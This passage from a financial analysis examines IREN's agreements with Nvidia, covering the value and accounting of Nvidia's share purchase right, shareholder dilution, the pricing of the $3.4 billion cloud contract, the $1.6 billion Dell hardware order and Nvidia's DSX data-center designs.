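| 100% | $1.25 billion | $0.22 billion |

At 80% volatility, the right lost 87% of its value while the shares lost 74%. Options usually fall by a larger percentage than the underlying shares because a lower share price also makes them less likely to be profitable to exercise.

These estimates assume that all 30 million rights vest, so they are too high. If IREN reached only its 2027 plan, a simple correction would cut the May value to about $0.67 billion. The true reduction is probably smaller, because IREN is most likely to fall short of 600,000 GPUs when its shares stay below $70, and the unvested rights would then have been worth little anyway. The formula also ignores the small fall in the share price from issuing new shares at a discount.

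The highlights of IREN's August results do not include a fair value for the right. Any figure in its accounts would come from the same kind of calculation, and the table shows how much the result depends on the volatility assumed.

### Dilution

IREN had 357.38 million shares outstanding at the end of May, according to Google Finance. Issuing 30 million more to Nvidia would increase the total by 8.4% and give Nvidia 7.7% of the company. A shareholder who had owned 1% of IREN would then own 0.92%.

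Existing shareholders would lose less in value than in ownership, because Nvidia would pay for its shares. If Nvidia bought all 30 million when the market price was $100, IREN's $35.7 billion value plus the new $2.1 billion would be divided among 387.4 million shares. Each share would be worth $97.70, a loss of 2.3%. The loss would grow with the market price, reaching 5% at $200, so it would be largest when existing shareholders had also gained the most.

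IREN can also issue shares in other ways, including through convertible notes that holders can exchange for shares at similar prices, so Nvidia's potential 7.7% stake could shrink before it buys anything. Selling new shares to cover the funding shortfall would dilute that stake much more. To raise $2.1 billion at $15 a share, IREN would have to issue 140 million shares, almost five times as many as Nvidia would receive for the same money. If Nvidia eventually pays $70 a share, IREN will get capital on much better terms than it could have obtained in late 2026.

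### Whether the right ties Nvidia to IREN's success

Roberts argued on the May call that the right makes Nvidia more than a financial investor, saying that its capital is "directly tied to execution" and that Nvidia "wins as we deliver". The terms give this some support. The right vests only as IREN installs GPUs, and it brings Nvidia no profit unless IREN's share price passes $70. Installing 600,000 GPUs would vest the whole right even if IREN rented them out at a loss, but IREN's share price would then probably stay too low for the right to be worth using.

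The argument is much weaker for losses. If IREN's shares never reach $70, Nvidia loses only whatever it gave for the right. An investor who spent $2.1 billion on ordinary shares at the 7 May closing price would have bought about 37 million, and would have lost more than $1.5 billion if the price then fell to $15. Nvidia would lose an opportunity worth perhaps $0.9 billion on the estimates above, but no cash. An option holder gets most of the benefit when IREN's risks succeed and bears little of the loss that shareholders suffer when they fail.

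Nvidia also has a much larger financial interest in selling hardware to IREN than in the purchase right. At $60,000 each, 600,000 GPUs would cost $36 billion, most of which would go to Nvidia and the rest to server makers and other suppliers. If the right fully vested and IREN's shares were at $100, Nvidia would gain $900 million from it. Nvidia would profit from the hardware sales even if IREN's shareholders did badly, as long as IREN paid its bills. The right to buy 50 shares that comes with each GPU was worth about $1,800 at the May estimate, or 3% of the GPU's price, and about $240 by December. The purchase right gives Nvidia another reason to help IREN grow, but it is unlikely to decide how Nvidia treats IREN when chips are scarce.

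That value also goes, unexpectedly, from customer to supplier. IREN is giving Nvidia something extra for each GPU it installs, which is the reverse of a discount. IREN presumably accepted this in return for the cloud contract, the public endorsement and whatever help Nvidia provides with the buildout. Whether it was a good exchange for IREN depends mostly on that help, which the two companies have described only in general terms.

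The timing of any cash is also a problem for IREN because, as The Next Web notes, Nvidia decides when to pay. IREN pays no dividends, so Nvidia would usually do better to wait even after the shares passed $70. It would keep its money and its protection against a fall, and it would still benefit from any further rise. An investor who wants only the profit therefore has little reason to pay before 2031. Nvidia might buy earlier for strategic reasons, such as gaining votes at shareholder meetings or supporting IREN publicly.

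An analyst at the broker Needham asked on the May call how IREN would finance the buildout. Roberts cited Nvidia's ability to invest as GPUs come into service, along with "other support mechanisms" that the companies were discussing. But Nvidia's right is least useful when IREN most needs money. If the shares are at $15, Nvidia will not exercise it, and capital from other investors will be expensive. If the shares are above $70, IREN can sell new ones to almost anyone at a good price. By August, IREN was calling itself well capitalized, citing $14 billion in cash, committed GPU loans and customer prepayments. It did not count the $2.1 billion from Nvidia.

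### How IREN would account for the right

A company that gives away something worth a billion dollars has to record it in its accounts, even if no cash changes hands. Deciding how is difficult for IREN because Nvidia is its customer, its main supplier and a possible investor, and American accounting rules treat each relationship differently.

If the right is a payment to a customer, IREN must normally subtract its value from revenue, because a seller who charges $100 and hands back $10 in shares has in effect charged $90. If the right is a payment to a supplier, IREN would add its value to the cost of the GPUs and depreciate it over their working lives. If it is a way of raising capital, IREN would record it on its balance sheet as equity or as a liability. IREN would have to revalue a liability every quarter, so the fall in its share price would have produced a gain in its accounts.

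A description by IREN's lawyers supports the customer treatment. Davis Polk's *IREN $2.1 billion private placement* states that IREN issued the rights "in connection with its commercial agreement" to provide GPU services to Nvidia at Childress. The vesting condition weighs against that treatment because it depends on how many GPUs IREN installs for all its customers, not on how much computing Nvidia rents. IREN and its auditor could reasonably divide the right's value between the two relationships.

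The choice could noticeably change how profitable the cloud contract looks, although Nvidia would pay IREN the same cash either way. Based on the May estimate of $1.07 billion, IREN would deduct a quarter of the value, about $270 million, from revenue over the contract's five years if it expected only the 150,000 GPUs of its 2026 plan to count. That is $54 million a year, or 8% of the $680 million that Nvidia is due to pay annually. If IREN judged full vesting to be probable and charged the whole value to this contract, the reduction would be 31%.

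For rights that count as equity, the rules generally fix the value on the day of the grant. IREN would then deduct amounts from the contract's revenue based on a share price of around $57, even though the right was worth only a fraction of its original value by December. The service for Nvidia is due to start in early 2027, so any deduction should first appear in IREN's accounts for that period.

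## Nvidia as a customer: the $3.4 billion cloud contract

Nvidia has agreed to pay IREN about $680 million a year in rent, nearly as much as IREN's entire revenue of $707 million in the year to June 2026. There is little doubt that Nvidia can pay, since it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, or about a year's rent every 13 hours. The larger risk is that IREN fails to start the service on time or to run it well enough.

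### What IREN has to provide

The contract covers five years of managed service on air-cooled Blackwell systems in about 60 megawatts of data halls at Childress. IREN must install the machines and run the software that lets Nvidia's teams use thousands of servers as one system, and it is counting on Mirantis for much of this.

Suppose an Nvidia researcher needs 1,000 GPUs for a week to train a model. Orchestration software, which decides which job runs on which machine, finds 1,000 idle GPUs with fast links between them and starts the program on them. It then monitors the servers and, if one fails, removes it from the job, brings in a spare and restarts the training from the last saved copy. IREN's engineers repair the broken server. With bare metal, Nvidia's staff would handle everything except the repair.

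If Nvidia pays only for working machines, IREN would lose $6.8 million a year in rent for each percentage point of time that faults keep them offline. Many cloud contracts also give the customer a credit when the provider misses its promised level of service. IREN has not disclosed what level it promised Nvidia.

Nvidia is an unusual customer because it probably understands these machines better than IREN, which runs them. It will notice poor work quickly, but it also has reasons to help. According to 金融界's summary of IREN's November earnings call, *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), IREN is working with Nvidia, Mirantis and CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, to improve how it installs and operates its systems.

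### The undisclosed terms

IREN has not said how many GPUs Nvidia will rent. If each uses about as much power as IREN's other air-cooled GPUs, the 60 megawatts would support roughly 25,000. That gives an approximate hourly price:

$680 million ÷ 25,000 GPUs ÷ 8,760 hours = about $3.10 per GPU-hour

The true number of GPUs could be higher. Anthony Lewis, IREN's chief financial officer, said in November that the company uses Nvidia software called Max LPS to fit more GPUs into each megawatt. GPUs seldom all draw full power at once, so IREN can install more than its power supply could feed at full load. The software slows them down when they would otherwise exceed the limit. If IREN fitted 10% more GPUs into the 60 megawatts for the same total rent, Nvidia would pay about $2.80 per GPU-hour.

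IREN has also not said whether Nvidia will pay any of the rent in advance. An advance would help IREN, which is spending about $1.6 billion on the servers before it receives any rent. The Energy Mag reported in August that customers in IREN's other recent contracts had prepaid 45–55% of the cost of their GPUs. A smaller prepayment by Nvidia is possible, but it probably did not prepay most of the cost, because in November Lewis was still seeking a loan for the air-cooled GPUs at Childress, backed by the contracts with Nvidia and an unnamed AI laboratory. He made the loan one of IREN's near-term priorities.

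The right to end the contract early may be the most important undisclosed term. If Nvidia left after two years, IREN would have collected less than $1.4 billion, which would not cover the price of the servers. Long computing contracts usually require a customer that leaves early to pay much of the remaining rent, unless the provider has failed to perform. If this contract does the same, IREN's protection would depend largely on how it defines failure, including how late IREN may start.

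Losing Nvidia would have done IREN little harm in November 2026, when IREN was signing new customers at higher prices, mostly for the air-cooled halls at Childress. But Nvidia has little reason to leave while it pays less than the market rate. It would have most reason to leave if rents fell well below the contract price, and IREN would then struggle to replace it on similar terms.

### The price per megawatt

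Dividing the rent by the power of the halls gives a price that investors often compare with IREN's other contracts:

$680 million ÷ 60 megawatts = $11.3 million per megawatt a year

IREN's contract with Microsoft brings in about $1.9 billion a year for 200 megawatts of IT load, or $9.5 million per megawatt. IREN has since signed five-year contracts at much higher prices, according to 金融界.

| Five-year contract | When signed | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Measure of power |
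|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $9.5 million | IT load |
| Nvidia | May 2026 | $11.3 million | Probably gross |
| Other customers | July–September 2026 | About $17 million | IT load |
| Another customer | October or early November 2026 | About $22 million | IT load |

Comparing Nvidia's price per megawatt directly with the other three is misleading, mainly because the power figures probably measure different things. IREN announced Nvidia's 60 megawatts in May, when it was giving its capacity in gross power, while the other three prices use IT load. Without adjustment, Nvidia appears to pay slightly more per megawatt than Microsoft and about half the price in the latest contract. Converting Nvidia's figure to IT load requires an estimate of how much of the 60 megawatts reaches the computers.

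In its May plan, IREN allotted 300 megawatts to the halls for Microsoft, which have 200 megawatts of IT load. At the same ratio, Nvidia's halls would have 40 megawatts of IT load, at a price of $17 million per megawatt. If cooling and losses took only a fifth of the power, the IT load would be 48 megawatts and the price about $14.2 million. So Nvidia probably pays $14–17 million per megawatt of IT load, which is close to the price of the five-year contracts IREN signed in the following quarter and 23–36% below the $22 million contract.

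Microsoft's liquid-cooled systems also use more power per GPU, so each megawatt supports fewer GPUs. Microsoft pays roughly $2.85 per GPU-hour for about 76,000 GPUs. Nvidia pays an estimated $3.10, only about 9% more, even though its price per megawatt of IT load is at least 49% higher. Most of the gap in price per megawatt therefore comes from the number of GPUs each megawatt supports. The GPU-hour prices still don't compare equal amounts of computing, because Microsoft is getting denser systems.

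A closer comparison is IREN's own May forecast of $1.8 billion a year from about 74,000 GPUs at its sites in British Columbia and Childress, which had 180 megawatts of mostly air-cooled capacity. That is $10 million per megawatt, compared with $11.3 million for Nvidia's contract, measured in the same way and at the same date. The forecast rests on IREN's assumptions about prices and use, and not all of that revenue was under contract. Still, Nvidia agreed to pay only about 13% more per megawatt than IREN expected to earn elsewhere, and the charge for managing the service could account for the difference.

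The latest contract is worth even more to IREN than its price because the customer agreed to prepay about 90% of the GPU cost, which IREN would otherwise have to borrow. If the GPUs cost $40 million per megawatt and the customer uses up its $36 million prepayment evenly over five years, the average balance would be $18 million. At 9% interest, the rate IREN pays on one of its recent GPU loans, the prepayment would save about $1.6 million per megawatt a year, so IREN would need a price of nearly $24 million to do equally well without it.

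The remaining gap is probably mainly because Nvidia signed before GPU rents rose sharply in the second half of 2026. IREN renewed contracts for its old H100s at twice their original price, although hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages. It also signed short contracts at more than $40 million per megawatt of IT load. Short contracts usually cost more per year because the provider risks having to find another customer for older machines, so that figure is a poor guide to what Nvidia would have paid for a five-year contract.

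If IREN had kept the Childress halls free until November and rented them out at $22 million per megawatt of IT load, it would have earned $200–376 million a year more than it will from Nvidia, or $1.0–1.9 billion more over five years. Part of this would have gone on more expensive servers. Lewis said shortages of memory and storage were pushing up GPU prices and that IREN passed the increases on to customers. But IREN was recovering its hardware costs faster than six months earlier, which suggests rents had risen more than costs.

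IREN could not have known in May how far rents would rise, and a long contract with a customer as strong as Nvidia also helps it borrow. Such customers can usually negotiate lower prices. Nvidia also received the right to buy IREN shares, which estimates based on May's share price value at 8–31% of the rent. Deducting that value would lower Nvidia's effective price to between $7.8 million and $10.4 million per megawatt of gross power. The low end is well below the $10 million IREN expected from other customers.

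### Why Nvidia rents back its own chips

Nvidia itself needs large GPU clusters to train AI models, develop software for robots and self-driving cars, and test whether its programs work reliably across thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put its multi-year cloud service agreements at $27.0 billion at the end of January 2026, up from $26.0 billion three months earlier, and said they supported "the growing needs of our research and development efforts".

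Nvidia was already renting computing on a large scale before it signed with IREN, whose contract would add about 13% to the January total. If the agreements in that total averaged five years, they would cost $5.4 billion a year, or about 15% of Nvidia's operating expenses at the pace of August to October 2026. IREN's rent would be less than 2% of those expenses.

It is less obvious why Nvidia doesn't put its own chips in its own data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the same quarter, so a product that sells for $100 costs Nvidia about $25 to supply. IREN has to recover the full $100 through the rent, along with the costs of the building and the loan, so Nvidia appears to be paying its own markup.

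Nvidia would save much less by keeping the chips when supplies are short. If it can sell every GPU it makes, keeping one for itself means losing a $100 sale, even though the GPU costs only $25 to make. If Nvidia owned the data center, it wouldn't have to pay for IREN's profit, but it would have to find the power, build or convert the buildings and hire people to run them. It could easily afford this, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that one quarter, more than eight times the IREN contract's total value. IREN's advantage is that it already has halls with power at Childress. Renting also leaves IREN with the aging GPUs when the contract ends.

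Nvidia may also want to help smaller cloud companies grow. Its largest customers, the hyperscalers (big general cloud companies), have great bargaining power, and two of them, Google and Amazon, also design their own AI chips. More neoclouds would give Nvidia more buyers. Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses was $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That was 44% of its data-center revenue, up from about 31% a year earlier. This category is much wider than neoclouds, so the figures show only that Nvidia now depends less on hyperscalers.

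Besides paying for computing, a contract with Nvidia can help a young cloud company borrow at lower rates, because lenders charge less when a financially strong customer has promised to pay. The Energy Mag reported that IREN borrowed at 6.0% against its Microsoft contract and at 9.0% for a project serving customers with weaker credit. On $1 billion of debt, that difference is $30 million a year in interest. IREN counts Nvidia as an investment-grade customer, meaning one that lenders consider unlikely to default, so IREN may be able to borrow against the Nvidia contract at a rate closer to 6.0%. This help costs Nvidia little extra if it needed the computing anyway.

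In its January commentary, Nvidia mentions only research and development. The other motives are inferred from its business, and the evidence for them is weaker. Not counting the purchase right, Nvidia agreed to pay only slightly more than IREN expected from other customers, so the price gives little sign of a subsidy. Nvidia most likely needed the computing and could have rented it from several companies. Its interest in IREN's growth may have influenced its choice.

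### Where the contract stood in late 2026

IREN had not earned any revenue from the contract by its results of 5 November 2026. Its backlog still included the full $3.4 billion from Nvidia, and the amount would have started to fall once IREN began recording revenue from the service. 金融界 gave the division of the $20.3 billion backlog:

| Customer | Backlog | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.6 billion | 47% |
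| AI developers, laboratories and sales partners | $7.2 billion | 36% |
| Nvidia | $3.4 billion | 17% |

Nvidia and Microsoft together account for the $13 billion that IREN says comes from investment-grade customers. Nvidia's contract is much smaller than Microsoft's, but it makes IREN less dependent on Microsoft when it seeks loans.

The service was still due to start in 2027. IREN's August target for 2026 capacity excluded the $700 million of annual revenue it expected from Nvidia, so the delay to that target did not by itself affect the Nvidia contract. On the November call, an analyst asked how much of the roughly 500 megawatts planned for 2027 already had customers. Daniel Roberts gave no total, but said that Nvidia would take part of it and that work on the air-cooled halls at Childress would go ahead that year.

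Even if IREN starts on time, it will probably earn less than $700 million from Nvidia in 2027, because it plans to bring the GPUs into service gradually. If 25% of them began work at the start of each quarter, Nvidia would pay $42.5 million in the first quarter, $85 million in the second, $127.5 million in the third and $170 million in the fourth. Revenue for the year would be $425 million, although the annual rate would reach $680 million by October. If the first GPUs were three months late and the rest followed at the same intervals, 2027 revenue would fall to $255 million.

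## The $1.6 billion purchase of Blackwell systems from Dell

IREN signed its cloud contract with Nvidia before it had the Blackwell systems to fulfill it. On 19 May 2026 it agreed to buy them from Dell for about $1.6 billion, or 47% of the $3.4 billion Nvidia is due to pay over five years. The rest of Nvidia's payments must cover power, staff, interest and converting the data halls. IREN will probably still make a profit, but how much depends on the cost of running the service and what the GPUs are worth in 2032.

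### The terms

The buyer is IE US Hardware 4 Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary of IREN, and the seller is Dell Marketing L.P. The "4" in the subsidiary's name suggests that IREN puts separate batches of hardware into separate companies. This can make borrowing easier, because a lender can take one batch of GPUs and the rent from it as security without a claim on IREN's other assets. Dell can also claim against the parent company, which guarantees the subsidiary's debt to Dell.

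IREN says the price includes GPUs, servers, storage, networking, ancillary equipment, integration services (assembling the parts into a working system and testing them together) and warranties. The list does not include work on the halls, such as new power feeds and air filters.

IREN must pay for each batch within 30 days of its shipment. That is better than paying in advance, but payment can still fall due before the equipment is ready to use. Suppose a quarter of the order, worth $400 million, ships on 1 December, and IREN needs three months to install and test it. IREN pays Dell by 31 December and cannot charge Nvidia until 1 March. At 7.5% interest, financing the $400 million for those two months costs $5 million.

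The public summary of the agreement does not list the number of GPUs, delivery dates or any penalty for late shipment. It mentions only "customary" warranties, indemnities and termination rights. IREN said it would file the full agreement with its annual report for the year to June 2026. The filed version would normally contain the delivery schedule and each side's remedies, though companies can black out prices and other sensitive terms.

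The $1.6 billion price may not be final. In August IREN warned that suppliers could raise prices on orders it had already placed, and that it could not always pass the increases on to customers. It did not say whether the warning applied to this order, or whether its contract with Nvidia lets it charge more if the hardware costs more.

### From Nvidia to Dell to IREN, and back to Nvidia

Nvidia sells the GPUs to Dell, Dell builds them into servers and sells those to IREN, and IREN rents the computing power to Nvidia. Nvidia is both the original supplier and the final customer. Reuters' *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026) mistakenly describes the $3.4 billion cloud contract as one with Dell. IREN's announcement of the purchase probably contributed to the mistake, because it names Dell as the supplier but refers to the customer's contract only as "previously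 announced".

A GPU needs other hardware to do useful work. In air-cooled Blackwell servers, Nvidia usually supplies eight GPUs on one board. The server maker adds memory, drives, network cards, power supplies, fans and ordinary processors to direct the work, and fits everything into a case that air can flow through. It then tests the finished server, because a fault is much easier to fix in a factory than in a data hall in Texas.

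If IREN bought the parts and hired a contractor to assemble them, it would need its own supply of memory and drives, both scarce in 2026, and would have to work out which supplier was responsible whenever a server failed. Dell buys these parts in far larger quantities, provides one warranty for the whole system, and has engineers who can help on site. In November, Dell's staff were testing the second of the halls IREN is building for Microsoft, according to 金融界.

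Dell also provides short-term credit. It must obtain the GPUs and other parts and build the servers before IREN owes anything, and IREN then has up to 30 days to pay. In return, Dell earns a margin on the sale, which adds to IREN's costs.

The chain also affects the timing of Nvidia's cash flows. Dell pays Nvidia for the GPUs around when it builds the servers, while Nvidia pays rent to IREN over five years. Neither Dell nor Nvidia has published how much of Dell's $1.6 billion price goes to Nvidia. If the share were 70%, Nvidia would receive about $1.1 billion near the start and pay out $3.4 billion over the five years.

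### How many GPUs the money buys

An order from two months earlier gives the best guide to the number of GPUs. In March, IREN (2026) agreed to buy more than 50,000 air-cooled B300s for Mackenzie and Childress, and expected to spend about $3.5 billion on them in the second half of the year. That sum covers servers, storage, networking, labor and other equipment as well as the GPUs:

$3.5 billion ÷ 50,000 GPUs = about $70,000 per GPU

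$1.6 billion ÷ $70,000 = about 23,000 GPUs

$680 million a year ÷ 23,000 GPUs ÷ 8,760 hours = about $3.40 per GPU-hour

These figures are estimates because IREN described the machines for Nvidia only as "air-cooled Blackwell systems", so they may not be B300s, and Dell's prices may have changed between March and May. The March total includes labor, while the May price includes warranties. The table gives the result for other prices.

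| Assumed cost per GPU, with other equipment | Number of GPUs | Nvidia's rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | About 26,700 | $2.90 |
| $70,000 | About 22,900 | $3.40 |
| $80,000 | 20,000 | $3.90 |

The power available at Childress suggests about 25,000 GPUs and a rent of $3.10 per GPU-hour. The two methods use different information and their estimates differ by less than 10%, so the true number of GPUs is probably between 20,000 and 27,000.

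At $3.40, Nvidia would pay about 22% more per GPU-hour than the roughly $2.80 IREN forecast in May for its other air-cooled GPUs. At $3.10, the premium would be about 11%. Some premium is reasonable because Nvidia is buying a managed service.

IREN took more risk with the March order than with the May one. In March it bought 50,000 GPUs before it had customers for all of them, arguing that ordering early would let it start service sooner. For the May order, it signed Nvidia as the customer first and bought the hardware twelve days later, so it knew what Nvidia would pay and roughly what the machines would cost before it had been committed to either for long.

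### What IREN could earn over five years

IREN has given both the cost of the hardware and the rent, so the number of GPUs isn't needed to estimate the total return. Running costs, interest and the value of the GPUs when the rental ends are unknown.

Electricity is a small part of the running costs. Using 60 megawatts around the clock for a year takes 525,600 megawatt-hours, which would cost $26 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, or 4% of the rent. IREN also has to pay for technicians, engineers, software, spare parts, insurance and network connections. Its AI cloud business kept 86% of revenue after direct costs from July to September 2026, but that figure excludes head office and sales costs, and a managed service needs more staff than bare metal.

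Those overheads cost IREN roughly $116 million in cash that quarter, the difference between its gross profit before depreciation, about $182 million, and its adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation), $66 million. Anthony Lewis, the chief financial officer, expected them to rise by $50–60 million in the next quarter. That would bring them to about $680 million a year, or 15% of revenue if IREN reaches $4.7 billion. If the Nvidia contract were charged its share of overheads, its margin would fall from 86% to about 71%.

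A 75% margin is therefore a reasonable starting point, and it implies running costs of $170 million a year. Depreciation is $320 million a year if IREN writes the hardware down to zero evenly over five years.

For interest, the example assumes a loan for 90% of the price, or $1.44 billion. That is the share of GPU costs IREN aims to fund through loans and customer prepayments, according to Ehsan (2026), in *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips*. The assumed rate is 7.5%, midway between the rates on two of IREN's recent GPU loans. If IREN repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, interest comes to $324 million in total, or an average of $65 million a year. The yearly profit before tax is then:

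$680 million − $170 million − $320 million − $65 million = $125 million

Over five years this comes to about $630 million, or 18% of the rent. The table shows how the total changes with the margin and the value of the GPUs when the contract ends. Payback is the time IREN needs to recover the $1.6 billion from rent, after running costs but before interest.

| Margin before depreciation and interest | Payback | Profit if the GPUs end up worthless | Profit if they keep 20% of their price | Profit if they keep 40% |
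|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 2.7 years | $1.00 billion | $1.32 billion | $1.64 billion |
| 75% | 3.1 years | $0.63 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.27 billion |
| 65% | 3.6 years | $0.29 billion | $0.61 billion | $0.93 billion |

If the GPUs were worthless at the end of the contract, IREN would need a margin of about 57% to break even. Ten more percentage points of margin would add $340 million over the contract, slightly more than the $320 million IREN would gain if the GPUs kept a fifth of their purchase price.

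The end value is harder to predict. If IREN could rent the GPUs out for two more years at half the price, with the same running costs, it would earn another $340 million, or 21% of what it paid. Rents on its old H100s doubled, which suggests that it might do better. But that happened during a severe shortage, and newer GPUs will offer more computing for the same power. IREN expected its first Rubin chips at the end of 2026, so the Blackwell systems will be a generation old when Nvidia starts using them.

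The table leaves out several costs. Each $1 million per megawatt that IREN spends converting the halls would reduce the profit by $60 million, unless later customers use the same improvements. If Dell's price rose by 10% and the rent stayed the same, IREN would lose another $160 million, more than a year's profit in the central example.

The purchase right matters more. On the May estimates, IREN gave Nvidia rights worth between $270 million and $1.07 billion, depending on how many vest, and IREN's shareholders would bear that cost. If the full $1.07 billion counted against this contract alone, it would exceed the profit in six of the table's nine cases, but that is probably too severe because IREN also hoped to gain Nvidia's support for the rest of its buildout.

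IREN's later contracts recover their hardware costs sooner than the Nvidia contract. By IREN's own method, which ignores overheads, the Nvidia contract takes about 2.7 years to pay back, compared with about two years for the three-year contracts IREN described in August. Ehsan reports that in November Lewis gave the example of a five-year contract at $20 million per megawatt, with half the GPU cost prepaid, which would pay back in about 18 months. The Nvidia contract would still bring in rent for more than two years after payback, compared with only one year for a three-year contract, so it protects IREN better than a three-year contract if rents fall.

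### From $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion

IREN announced the Dell purchase with an ARR target of $4.4 billion in the headline, up from $3.7 billion. The extra $0.7 billion is the yearly revenue from the Nvidia contract of 7 May, not from a new customer. IREN added it to the target once it had ordered the systems needed to earn it.

The $4.4 billion has three parts: $1.9 billion a year from Microsoft, $0.7 billion from Nvidia and an estimated $1.8 billion from other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress. IREN had signed customers for the first two, but the third was its own forecast. A footnote to the announcement describes the total as "not fully contracted". Based on the 7 May figures, IREN still had to find customers for $1.3 billion of it, or 30%.

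IREN had found customers by late August, when its contracted ARR of $4.7 billion, including Nvidia, exceeded its May target. The main uncertainty was then whether IREN could get the machines running. In November, it delayed its target for the ARR excluding Nvidia by one to two months.

### Deliveries and the missing loan

Most of the evidence that Dell can supply IREN on a large scale comes from another order. In November 2025 IREN agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of GPUs and equipment from Dell for the Microsoft contract. A year later, all the GPUs for the third of Microsoft's four halls had arrived, and Daniel Roberts expected those for the fourth within weeks. He gave no such delivery details for the Nvidia contract's machines, saying only that the air-cooled work at Childress would go ahead in 2027.

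In May IREN said it was "advancing GPU financing" for the Dell purchase. In November it was still seeking that loan, which another customer's contract would also back. If the loan covered 90% of the price, IREN would borrow $1.44 billion for the Nvidia machines and have to find the other $160 million itself.

Timing matters because IREN must pay within 30 days of each shipment, and it needs most of the first machines around the turn of the year to begin service in early 2027. It could pay from the $3.5 billion of unrestricted cash it had at the end of September, but the full order would use 45% of that while other projects also need funding. If IREN had paid for everything and service started a month late, it would incur about $10 million in interest, at 7.5%, and wait another month for up to $57 million of rent.

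## The DSX design and the aim of 5 gigawatts

The $1.6 billion Dell order will fill about 60 megawatts of halls at Childress. Nvidia and IREN's aim of "up to 5 gigawatts" is more than 80 times as large, and at the same price per megawatt, the equipment alone would cost about $133 billion. The companies describe this capacity as "DSX-aligned", which suggests that IREN will plan its sites around Nvidia's designs. Neither company's May release lists the parts of DSX that IREN must use, and Nvidia lets other builders choose the parts they want.

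### What DSX is

Nvidia unveiled DSX on 28 October 2025 at a conference in Washington, D.C. In *Omniverse DSX Advances "Co-Design" Approach to Gigascale AI Factories*, Miller (2025) says DSX aims to design the building and the hardware together. Developers could once build a data center before choosing the servers, because most servers needed similar power and cooling. That no longer works well when a single rack holds 72 GPUs and needs liquid cooling.

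The first version of DSX centered on simulation in Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building 3D models of real places. According to Tom's Hardware, it covered sites from 100 megawatts to several gigawatts, and Nvidia tested it at its research center in Manassas, Virginia. In March 2026, Nvidia added a reference design for Vera Rubin, which pairs Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera processors (NVIDIA, 2026). By June the reference designs also included civil, structural and architectural plans, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories*. In October Nvidia introduced the DSX POD, a modular, factory-built data center, according to *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026). DSX has grown considerably since IREN agreed in May to align its sites with it.

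In December 2026, NVIDIA listed six components on its product page:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reference designs | Give plans for the building, power, cooling, racks and network, for each GPU generation |
| DSX Sim | Simulates a site before and after construction |
| DSX MaxLPS | Gets more computing from a fixed amount of power |
| DSX Flex | Adjusts computing to signals from the grid, and combines grid power with on-site generation and storage |
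| DSX Exchange | Passes data between the computers and the power and cooling equipment |
| DSX OS | Sets up, shares, monitors and repairs the machines |

Much of the software is open source, but the reference designs are available only to members of Nvidia's partner network, according to Nvidia's documentation. An IREN shareholder therefore can't compare the halls at Sweetwater with the designs they are supposed to follow.

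### From a digital model to running racks

Suppose an operator has 100 megawatts of grid power and wants to install Rubin systems. Its engineers adapt the Rubin reference design to the land, climate and local water supply, then build a digital twin, a 3D model that also simulates how the equipment behaves. Eaton, Schneider Electric, Trane and other manufacturers supply ready-made models of their generators, switchgear and cooling systems. The engineers can simulate a pump failure on a hot afternoon and see which racks overheat. They can also move a pipe in the model at almost no cost and avoid having to move it in the finished hall, which could delay the opening by weeks.

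The operator can also simulate the GPUs and the network with a tool called DSX Air, so staff can practice setting up the cluster before the hardware arrives. Nvidia reports that CoreWeave has shortened its testing this way, but does not say by how many days.

With the DSX POD, the operator would receive containers with the computers already inside, instead of racks delivered to a finished building. Foxconn will build the first ones in Houston and expects to have them ready in early 2027, according to Yicai's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026). Nvidia advertises installation in as little as 14 days at a prepared site. But a prepared site already has its grid connection, so the POD shortens only the last stage.

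Once the racks have power, DSX OS runs the cluster day to day. NVIDIA's documentation describes tools that install the basic software, share GPUs among jobs, find faulty machines and help interrupted jobs recover. These tools overlap with the software IREN acquired with Mirantis. IREN can combine the two, because DSX OS is modular and much of it runs on Kubernetes, as Mirantis's software does. The overlap suggests that Mirantis's engineers and support staff may be worth more to IREN than its software.

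DSX Exchange connects this software to the building's controls. If a cooling pump slows down, for example, the software can reduce the work on the affected racks before they overheat. In an ordinary data center, separate teams often run the cooling and the computers, using different software, so this response takes longer.

### How much more computing DSX gets from a megawatt

Nvidia's largest numerical claim is that MaxLPS, the power software IREN already uses, allows up to 40% more GPUs for the same number of megawatts.

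IREN's halls for Microsoft have about 3.9 kilowatts of capacity per GPU, so 100 megawatts would be enough for about 25,600 GPUs. A 40% increase would bring the number to about 35,900. IREN paid roughly $76,000 per GPU for Microsoft's systems, including other equipment. At that price, the extra 10,300 GPUs would cost about $780 million.

Computing output would probably rise by less than 40%, because the software sometimes slows the GPUs down. NVIDIA promised up to 30% more throughput from DSX Max-Q, which appears to be an earlier name for MaxLPS. If 40% more GPUs produced 30% more computing, each GPU would do about 7% less work. That makes more sense for an operator with plenty of money and too little power than for one that has spare power but must borrow to buy every GPU.

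The evidence for these gains comes mostly from Nvidia and companies that work with it. In March, Nvidia claimed that operators could fit up to 30% more AI equipment into the same power, as reported in GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. By December it claimed up to 40%. Neither figure shows what a typical site would gain. Phaidra, which sells software for controlling data-center cooling, combined its product with Max-Q and puts the gain at about 10%. Phaidra isn't a neutral source either, but its lower figure may be closer to what an operator could expect from better cooling control alone.

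One test of DSX Flex is more promising as independent evidence because a utility is taking part. GamesBeat reported in June that Silicon Valley Power, which supplies Santa Clara, was running a pilot of several megawatts with Emerald AI, a company that makes software for adjusting data centers' power use. The utility has to keep its grid stable, so it has good reason to check whether the data center reduces its demand when asked.

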